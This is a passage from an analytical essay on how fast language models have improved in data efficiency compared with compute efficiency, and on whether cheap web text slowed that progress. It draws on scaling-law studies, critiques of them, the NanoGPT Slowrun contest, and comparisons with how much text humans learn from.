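The shares also show that neither kind of efficiency contributed much once developers started to build much larger models. Between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3, 93% of the predicted improvement came from using more parameters and more data. Efficiency's share was small because scale grew faster. The formula assumes the same rate of efficiency growth throughout, so the small share doesn't mean that efficiency grew slowly in those years.

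### Why the split is unreliable

Newer models in the dataset also tend to be larger and to have more training text, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of scale. It is even harder to tell whether models improved over time in their use of parameters or their use of data. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their data, the resamples that gave faster progress in parameter efficiency gave slower progress in data efficiency. The combined estimate for compute stayed positive in about 95% of resamples, but neither rate on its own differed significantly from zero in the first version of the paper.

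Different methods give very different splits. The yearly growth factors below follow from the constants that Ho and colleagues list for several versions of their analysis.

| Version of the analysis | Effective parameters | Effective data | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Adds a term for loss that no model can remove | 1.12 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Uses all models and allows for similarity within papers | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
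| Adds a separate effect for transformers | 0.64 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Counts tokens processed instead of dataset size | 0.60 | 23 | 14 |
| Main analysis, revised version | 0.99 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

One version of the analysis implies that data became 23 times as effective every year while parameters lost 40% of their effectiveness, which is hard to believe. But that version uses a more suitable definition of data, since C ≈ 6ND depends on tokens processed. The main analysis counts only the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model passed over it.

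Data efficiency grows faster than parameter efficiency in every row, but this is not robust support for the result. The researchers also tested formulas that allow only one of the two to improve, and these predicted the loss of models left out of the fit almost as well. The average squared error was 0.0486 when both could improve, 0.0487 when only data efficiency could and 0.0493 when only parameter efficiency could. With no improvement in either, it rose to 0.0631. The data therefore show that newer models got more out of their resources, but give little evidence of whether the gain was in data efficiency, parameter efficiency or both.

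Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since called the split weak evidence. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, he writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gains to parameter efficiency. He considers the overall compute estimate much more stable.

Even a precise estimate of effective data would combine two kinds of progress, better text and better use of the same text, which Ho and colleagues can't distinguish. Their tests are especially sensitive to the choice of training text because two of the three come from Wikipedia. They cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) Changing the training text alone therefore cut perplexity by 32%, as much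 as Ho and colleagues attribute to nearly four years of progress.

Some of the measured progress may also come from letting models read more of the preceding text before each prediction. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. Longer contexts make predictions easier, but they don't necessarily mean a model learned more from each training token.

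The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of resources at every scale, so the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales could appear in the results as steady progress. Ho and colleagues tested a formula with different exponents for transformers and older networks. It predicted slightly worse than their main one, but their data may be too noisy to reveal a difference in exponents.

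### Whitfill's critique

The formula gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods than others, and that this probably affects how much data they use. If so, the estimates of data efficiency can be badly wrong.

If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The formula includes dataset size but not the quality of each developer's methods, so it attributes all of the advantage to the data. The estimated benefit of adding data, β, is then too high. The growth rate of data efficiency is b divided by β, so the estimate of that rate is too low.

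The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A company with much better methods may be able to release the leading model after training on a modest dataset, and have no reason to collect more data. Good methods would then be correlated with small datasets, which would make β too low and the estimate of progress too high. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible and doesn't claim to know which is more common.

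To find out how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues, with data efficiency set to grow about 1.6-fold a year. The standard analysis estimated only 1.2-fold growth when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 2.5-fold when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much methods differ between developers, which he had to assume.

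Whitfill also compared the fitted value of β with experiments. Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04, while Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit of DeepMind's training runs gives about 0.37. DeepMind used the same methods in all its runs, so differences between developers can't have biased that figure. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 reduces the growth rate of data efficiency about ninefold, from 0.9 (2.5-fold a year) to 0.1 (1.1-fold a year). Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

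One such reason is that DeepMind's β describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, while the formula without E covers the whole loss. For a model with GPT-3's size and token count, the corrected DeepMind formula predicts that doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22% but the total loss by only 1.5%. With β = 0.04, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 2.7%. If that term makes up about half of the loss, the total falls by 1.3%, close to the 1.5% from DeepMind's formula.

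If this explains most of the difference, then replacing β but not b mixes two incompatible scales, and the ninefold correction is too large. Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing E matters much, because adding it barely changed their exponents. But that version of their analysis estimated E at about zero for WikiText-103, whereas DeepMind's corrected value for its own data is 1.8. It is therefore hardly a test of how a large irreducible loss would affect the exponents.

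Whitfill's main argument doesn't depend on the ninefold figure. Researchers can't be sure whether an estimated trend like this one is too fast or too slow unless they can measure differences in methods between developers or run experiments that hold methods fixed.

### Image recognition shows the opposite pattern

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had used a similar approach for models that classify photographs in the ImageNet dataset. Their formula predicts a model's accuracy from its effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow over time. They found that most progress saved compute.

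Effective compute grew about 2.7-fold a year, while effective data grew about 1.5-fold. In comparisons between well-known models, compute-saving improvements explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the gain in accuracy as data-saving ones. Compute-saving improvements explained 36.0% of the gain from AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to ViT-e, a much larger recent transformer, while data-saving improvements explained 5.6%. Epoch AI's summary of the result, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, describes more than 75% of algorithmic progress as compute-saving.

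This result doesn't follow from the arithmetic that makes data efficiency trail in language models. Erdil and Besiroglu define data as the number of images in the training set, not the number processed. Developers trained many of the older models with many passes over the same 1.28 million images, which meant they could save compute by making fewer passes or shrinking the model without changing the size of the dataset.

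This definition also limits how far the result applies to language models. If a better optimizer lets an image model learn the same amount in half as many passes over its data, Erdil and Besiroglu's method counts the improvement as a compute saving. In a language model trained for a single pass, the same improvement would halve the tokens needed, and most people would call it a gain in data efficiency. Part of the difference between the two fields may therefore come from how researchers separate data efficiency from compute efficiency.

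The estimate for data is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a 37% annual decline to 3.8-fold growth, while the interval for compute runs from 1.3-fold to 8.6-fold. The researchers had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the data estimates realistic. The results are consistent with data efficiency lagging far behind compute efficiency or not lagging at all.

Florian Dorner measured data efficiency directly in 2021 by examining how much practice reinforcement learning programs needed to master Atari games and simulated physical tasks. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that the best programs' data efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, a 1.6- to 5.3-fold gain each year. That is about as fast as the estimated gains in compute efficiency for images and text, so slow progress in data efficiency isn't a general feature of machine learning.

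### How fast did compute efficiency improve?

Estimates of compute efficiency gains also vary so widely that it's easy to find one that makes data efficiency appear to lag. In the studies Ho reviews, most central estimates fall between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, but the uncertainty ranges together stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. After updating the data, he gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year for his own 2024 study.

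Some studies fit a formula, as Ho and colleagues did, while others pick a level of capability and track how little compute developers have needed to reach it. The second method is more direct, but its estimates often depend on a few models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

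The measured rate of improvement also depends on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Older designs would need enormous compute to reach 88%, so almost any newer design looks like a huge improvement.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far and estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. Both estimates include training after the main run, which the 2024 study leaves out.

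None of these faster estimates can be split into savings in parameters and savings in tokens, because they start from total training compute.

### The rates side by side

The table lists yearly growth factors. A dash means the estimate doesn't cover that quantity. The rates for the dataset experiment and the NanoGPT speedrun come from the previous two sections.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute efficiency | Data efficiency | Tokens used |
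|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version, 2012 to 2023 | 2.6 | 2.5 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, revised version | 3.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Whitfill's rough correction to the first version | – | 1.1 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 2.7 | 1.5 | – |
| Newer datasets and model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.25, if savings split evenly | – |
| NanoGPT speedrun, since GPT-2 | 1.6 | about 1.6, at a fixed active size | – |
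| Anson Ho's best guess, including later training | 10 | – | – |
| MIRI, 2023 to 2025, including later training | 16 to 60 | – | – |
| GPT-3 to Llama 3 405B, 2020 to 2024 | – | – | 2.7 |
| GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2020 to 2026 | – | – | 2.2 |

The 10-fold estimate for compute is far higher than the 1.25- and 1.6-fold estimates for data, but the studies cover different periods, model sizes and stages of training. When a single study estimates both for language models, the two are much closer. In the speedrun they are nearly equal because contestants kept the active model size almost fixed. In the dataset experiment, the gap comes from assuming that the savings split evenly between parameters and tokens, so it isn't evidence of how they actually split.

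The growth in training tokens doesn't show that data efficiency has lagged behind compute efficiency either. Developers have increased the number of tokens they use two- to threefold a year, about as fast as effective data grew according to Ho and colleagues' first estimate, but they could have done so whether data efficiency was rising quickly or not at all.

Only the table's image recognition comparison supports the view that data efficiency has improved more slowly than compute efficiency without relying on arithmetic or on mixing different studies, and its estimate for data isn't statistically significant. For language models, the only fitted comparison between parameters and data suggests the opposite, but the result is too fragile to be strong evidence.

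The case for a lag is stronger if data efficiency means learning more from the same text. Steven Byrnes estimates that mixture-of-experts models, which mainly save parameters, have cut training compute about as much as all the other architectural and training improvements he counts combined. Only part of the saving from those other improvements comes from using fewer tokens. By these rough figures, gains in parameter efficiency have at least matched gains in learning per token and may well have exceeded them.

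Counting the gains from better text reverses the comparison. In the experiment with datasets and recipes from 2019 to 2025, newer data saved more compute than newer recipes did, and most of that saving should count as data efficiency. The evidence is therefore consistent with a modest lag in how well models learn from a given text, but not with a general lag in reducing the number of tokens they need.

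## Did cheap data slow progress in data efficiency?

Cheap data probably slowed progress on methods that save tokens by using extra compute. When researchers in 2025 and 2026 limited the text and let compute grow, they soon found several-fold savings, mostly with techniques that others had developed years earlier. But the experiments were tiny, and the same methods would cost too much to use on a leading model. Even with the largest reported saving, models would still need thousands of times more text than a person does.

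### The argument

Developers could collect web text at almost no cost, while compute was expensive and scarce. A method that halved the tokens needed but used more compute overall would have given them a worse model for the same money. Researchers therefore had little reason to look for such methods, and data efficiency improved less than it could have.

Suppose each training token costs c to process and q to obtain. A method that cuts the number of tokens by a factor of s, but multiplies total compute by M, lowers the total cost only if

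(M − 1) × c < (1 − 1/s) × q.

When text is free, q is zero, and a method that raises total compute can't lower the total cost. Developers should accept a lot of extra compute to save tokens when text is expensive.

Training text would have been very expensive if developers had paid people to write it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated that the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

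If the wage bill were $300 billion, a million tokens would cost about $3,200. Training Llama 3 405B on a million tokens costs about $3.40 in compute, assuming an H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At those prices, a method that needed a fifth as many tokens would be worth using even if it took 750 times as much compute.

These figures exaggerate how much free text changed developers' incentives. People had already written the text for other reasons, so developers could probably have licensed it for much less than the cost of writing it again. But any substantial price would have made it worthwhile to use some extra compute to train on less text.

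The argument doesn't apply to methods that save tokens without raising total compute, such as Muon and Canon layers. M is below 1 for these methods, so they are worth using whatever text costs. Developers who were short of compute had a strong reason to look for such methods.

Developers may also neglect worthwhile improvements for reasons other than cheap data. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites reported efficiency gains of six- to ninefold from better data, but notes that most open projects spend the vast majority of their compute on training runs. Better data saves compute as well as tokens, so the low price of text can't explain that choice.

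### Was text plentiful and compute scarce?

Both conditions seem to have held until about 2024. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web (the part search engines cover) holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They project an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens in 2028, after adjusting for the large share that is of little use for training and for the several passes developers can make over the better parts. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that stock, and Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion, about 4%.

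The 2024 revision of "Will we run out of data?" found that training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. They would run out about a year earlier if they trained their largest models on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

Published token counts have since grown more slowly. The trend would have taken them from about 10 trillion in 2024 to almost 60 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion. Developers of open models still seem to be using far less text than is available.

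OpenAI's researchers had already described a shortage of data in an April 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5. In excerpts that Lockwood published, one of them said OpenAI had worked in a "compute-constrained environment" through GPT-4 but had become "much more data bound" in some respects with GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording, quotes a participant as saying that deep learning had been about compute efficiency for decades. The participant expected researchers to start "stacking data efficiency wins" of 10% or 20% each.

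These remarks are good evidence about OpenAI's priorities because they come from people who worked on the model, but they don't show how much more progress OpenAI would have made with different ones. They also don't contradict the estimate that web text will last until about 2028, since a developer can run short of high-quality text long before running out of web pages.

### What happens when text is limited and compute is free?

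If cheap text slowed progress in data efficiency, researchers should make rapid gains when they can't add text and don't have to save compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with any amount of compute.

The baseline followed common practice by making repeated passes over the text with a fairly large model, and both the number of passes and the model's size were tuned. Beyond a certain point, increasing either one raised the loss, because the model fitted details of its training text that didn't help it predict new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

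Stronger weight decay solved much of this problem. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, which discourages memorization. Developers often copy GPT-3's setting of 0.1, but the best setting for the larger models in these experiments was 3.2. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, even at 140 times the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to tokens.

The researchers also trained several models separately, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions. The average is more accurate than a single model because each model tends to learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

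| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one 1.4-billion-parameter model | about 3.47 | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models | – | 3.75-fold |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

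The data saving is how many times as much text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The largest saving from models the researchers actually trained was 3.75-fold, not 5.17-fold.

None of the main methods was new. Kim and colleagues point out that before large language models, the best models on the small Penn Treebank collection also used ensembles and strong regularization (techniques such as weight decay that limit overfitting). Researchers used these methods when text was scarce, which fits the argument that abundant text made them unattractive.

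The ensemble's compute use also fits this explanation. Its five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, assuming 16 passes each, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies. A developer with unlimited text could use the same compute to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion new tokens, whereas the ensemble only matched what the baseline would achieve with 750 million.

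The final model can run with little compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of its total parameters.

### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs turned the same question into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Contestants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Some tracks have a time limit, but the unlimited track allows up to 64 H100 processors for a week, or roughly 100,000 times the compute of an ordinary single pass.

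*q0*, a paper by Q Labs and a Princeton researcher, measures data efficiency against the best results from ordinary nanochat models of three sizes. Those models reached a loss of 3.05 with 1 billion tokens, so an entry that reaches the same loss with 100 million counts as 10 times as data-efficient. The table uses the same method for records in the unlimited track.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data efficiency | Compute relative to one ordinary pass |
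|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One 2.7-billion-parameter model with strong regularization | 3.402 | 3.9-fold | 90 |
| February 27 | Ensemble of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2-fold | 800 |
| March 7 | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0-fold | 1,900 |
| March 19 | Larger models that run some layers repeatedly | 3.045 | 10.1-fold | 11,000 |
| April 23 | More models and several design changes | 3.001 | 12.1-fold | 33,000 |

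The compute figures are estimates from processor time, based on Q Labs' figure of 30 seconds for one ordinary pass and the assumption that this figure refers to the contest's standard machine with eight H100s.

Q Labs announced the tenfold result three weeks after the contest began. The record-holding ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total. In June, *q0* raised the figure to 12.9-fold by making 960 passes over the text in total. It saved a new version every two passes, taught each version partly from the one before and combined the most useful ones, instead of training every model from scratch.

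These gains came quickly, but the comparison with ordinary nanochat models exaggerates them. At 100 million tokens, the nanochat models did very badly, with a loss of 4.73. The network in *q0* reached 3.80 after one pass of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

| Training in *q0* | Total passes | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3-fold |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0-fold |
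| Eight separately trained models | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0-fold |
| Full method | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0-fold |
| Full method | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9-fold |

Even one pass therefore counts as a 2.3-fold improvement, and four passes count as a fourfold one. Going from 4 passes to 960 took about 240 times as much processing and raised data efficiency by a further factor of 3.2. This further gain is close to the 3.75-fold saving that Kim and colleagues measured against a baseline that already used repeated passes.

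The one-hour track is a better test of how fast methods improved, because compute hardly changed. Between February 26 and April 26, contestants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 while training time rose from 47 to 59 minutes. By the same reference curve, data efficiency improved from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold, or about 26% a month.

That is fast, but contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had improved about as quickly when they could use as much text as they liked and were judged on training time. They cut the tokens needed from 10 billion to 2.67 billion in about five months, roughly 30% a month by the same measure. Q Labs acknowledges that the speedrun improved data efficiency, since using less data is one way to train faster. A new contest also tends to start with easy gains. Several of the one-hour records came from existing techniques, such as a different activation function and averaging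 the parameters from different points in training.

The two contests also give a rough estimate of how much more computing time it takes to reach the same loss with less text. In March 2026, a Slowrun entry reached a loss of 3.278 in 56 minutes using 100 million tokens. Speedrun contestants had reached 3.28 in three minutes using 730 million tokens, on the same type of machine. The Slowrun entry needed about a seventh as much text but 19 times as much computing time. The comparison is approximate because the contests may use different held-out samples of FineWeb. Still, developers who could get more text for free would have no reason to choose the Slowrun method.

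### Would the savings survive at larger scale?

Nobody has tested these methods on nearly as much text as leading models are trained on. Llama 3's training set was 156,000 times the size of Slowrun's. Q Labs describes scaling as an open question. The results in *q0* also mostly come from one training run per configuration.

Kim and colleagues have some evidence that the savings persist as datasets grow. They repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated saving stayed above fivefold. Their fitted trends suggest that it would remain about the same with more text. However, those trends rely on four dataset sizes and several layers of extrapolation, and Llama 3's training set was nearly 10,000 times the size of the largest dataset tested.

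Compute is a more serious obstacle. If the five-model ensemble were scaled to 15 trillion tokens at the same ratio of parameters to tokens, each model would have 105 trillion parameters. Training all five for 16 passes would take about 7.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 1,500 times Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest existing training run. Compute rises with the square of the dataset size because the models must grow in proportion to the data.

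Developers could use smaller models and fewer passes, but that would probably save less training text. Stronger weight decay is easy to try. Some methods from small contests are later used in large models, as METR notes of Muon, although Muon's advantage seems to shrink in controlled tests as models grow.

The methods are more practical for specialized subjects, where text is scarce. Kim and colleagues continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text:

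| Training | Tokens of mathematical text | Average score on three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3 |
| Default settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Default settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold data saving. But about half of the improvement over the default settings came from smaller batches and repeated passes, and similar tuning might also have improved the 73-billion-token run. The saving would probably be smaller if both runs were equally tuned.

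### Fields where data was not free

Reinforcement learning offers a comparison, because researchers in that field often judge programs by how much practice they need. Florian Dorner measured yearly efficiency gains of 1.6- to 5.3-fold there, which shows that rapid progress is possible when researchers aim for it.

Dorner's estimates don't show that free text slowed progress in language models' data efficiency, because Ho and colleagues' estimates for language models are within the same range. Many of the programs Dorner studied also trained in simulators, where more data takes only more compute, so their data wasn't expensive in the way paid writing would be.

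Image recognition provides some evidence against the argument. Researchers working on ImageNet mostly used the same photographs, so they had a reason to make their models learn more from each one, yet most of their algorithmic progress saved compute. If a fixed dataset were enough to make researchers focus on data efficiency, more of that progress should have reduced the data needed.

The ImageNet result is weak evidence, though, because the data estimate has the problems discussed in the previous section. The dataset wasn't entirely fixed either, since Epoch AI attributes about 10% of overall progress to larger datasets.

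The later stages of language model training may be the most relevant comparison, because developers pay for much of the data. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that high-quality human data for these stages costs more than the additional compute. The post cites a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which sells such data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

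Developers do use extra compute to get more out of this data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel treats this as a sign of inefficiency, but we would also expect it if the cheap-data argument is right, since developers use more compute per task when tasks are expensive to produce.

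Paying for data hasn't made models efficient learners. Patel reports that developers need hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each skill, such as preparing legal documents. Developers can spread that cost over billions of uses of the finished model, which weakens their incentive to economize on data.

### Is data efficiency simply hard?

Another explanation is that progress would have been slow even if text had been expensive, because researchers don't know how to build a model that learns much more from the same text. Patel argues that recent improvement came mainly from more and better data, and that there has been little clear progress in learning from less data.

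Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, based on an average of 2,000 words an hour. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that is true only at the top of the range. Developers of several large open models have reported training on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 180,000 times Patel's estimate for a person. Daniel Selsam, who took part in OpenAI's conversation about GPT-4.5, put the gap at 100,000-fold to a millionfold or more.

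Slowrun contestants use about half as many tokens as Patel's estimate for a childhood. The best *q0* ensemble answered 49% of the easy ARC questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25%. If its 12.9-fold saving applied to a 15-trillion-token model, the model would still need 1.2 trillion tokens, almost 6,000 times Patel's estimate.

Larger models can't close the gap under the usual scaling laws. Patel notes that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, perhaps 20 times as many as a leading model has parameters. But even an infinitely large model would need only about 7 to 9 times fewer tokens than a compute-optimal one, as calculated earlier. This limit assumes ordinary single-pass training, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from a better learning method.

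One objection to the human comparison is that evolution did much of the training in advance. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model. Its roughly 3 billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have produced a good learning procedure and good goals for it.

That reply makes it unlikely that people are born with anything like the contents of a trained model. It also implies that a much more efficient learning procedure exists and has a short description. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, so researchers may not find it quickly even if its description is short.

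People also learn from their senses. Patel estimates that counting sights, sounds and other sensations would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap with a model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls to 150-fold. But Patel argues that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as others, so the missing sense can't be essential. However, they still learn from their other senses and by acting on the world, which may replace much of what they miss.

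Comparing the number of tokens people and models learn from has a more basic problem, which is that they don't learn the same things. A leading model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, and no person knows all of that. The model needs some of its trillions of training tokens for this breadth. Nobody has measured how many tokens a model would need to match only what a typical adult knows and can do, so the ratio of a model's total tokens to a person's isn't a clean measure of learning ability.

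Breadth doesn't fully explain why models need more data than people. Patel points out that a programmer who has finished school can learn a new language without a hundred teachers, while a trained model still needs large amounts of practice for each new skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience.

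Driving data and robot demonstrations were never free the way web text was. Companies that rely on them have had good reason to reduce the data they need, yet their systems remain far less data-efficient than people. This is the best evidence that cheap data doesn't fully explain the slow progress in data efficiency.

Some researchers had also worked with limited text when text was still free for developers. BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, has entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, an amount chosen to resemble a child's exposure to language. Slowrun puts more emphasis on using a lot of compute, so it explores methods that most BabyLM entrants couldn't afford.

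### What would separate the two explanations?

The current gap in data efficiency between language models and people can't settle whether cheap data slowed progress. The gap shows how much room for improvement remains, but not how fast researchers have improved data efficiency. A large gap could mean that progress is hard or that few people tried.

A larger version of Kim and colleagues' experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take 100 billion tokens, tune an ordinary model carefully, and then measure how much text they could save by using 100 times as much compute. If the saving remained three- or fourfold, developers would have overlooked a real opportunity because text was free. If it shrank toward nothing, the gains at 100 and 200 million tokens would be weak evidence that leading developers had missed much.

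Contests with fixed text and fixed compute could show how soon progress runs out. In Slowrun's unlimited track, the 12.1-fold record took about three times as much computing time as the tenfold record, even with better methods. Similar contests run over several years, with new text occasionally so that contestants can't tune to one sample, would show whether researchers keep finding improvements after using the familiar ones.

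If abundant data slowed progress in data efficiency, and OpenAI's researchers are right that text has become a constraint, data efficiency should improve faster relative to compute efficiency after 2025 than it did before. Moonshot AI's focus on token efficiency in Kimi K2 suggests that developers' priorities have started to change. But developers rarely publish the comparisons needed to measure such a shift, and a general increase in research effort could speed up both kinds of progress.

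Small improvements alone would take a long time to match human learning. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 60 to 120 gains of 10% to 20% each, even if none overlapped. Earlier experiments found that such gains do overlap.

The evidence so far suggests that because text was free, researchers neglected methods that reduce the data needed by perhaps three- to fourfold in small experiments, beyond what ordinary repeated passes over the data provide. Those methods require so much compute that developers were probably right to ignore them. The rest of the gap with people is at least a hundredfold, even with a generous allowance for what people learn through their senses, and it more likely remains because nobody knows how to close it.
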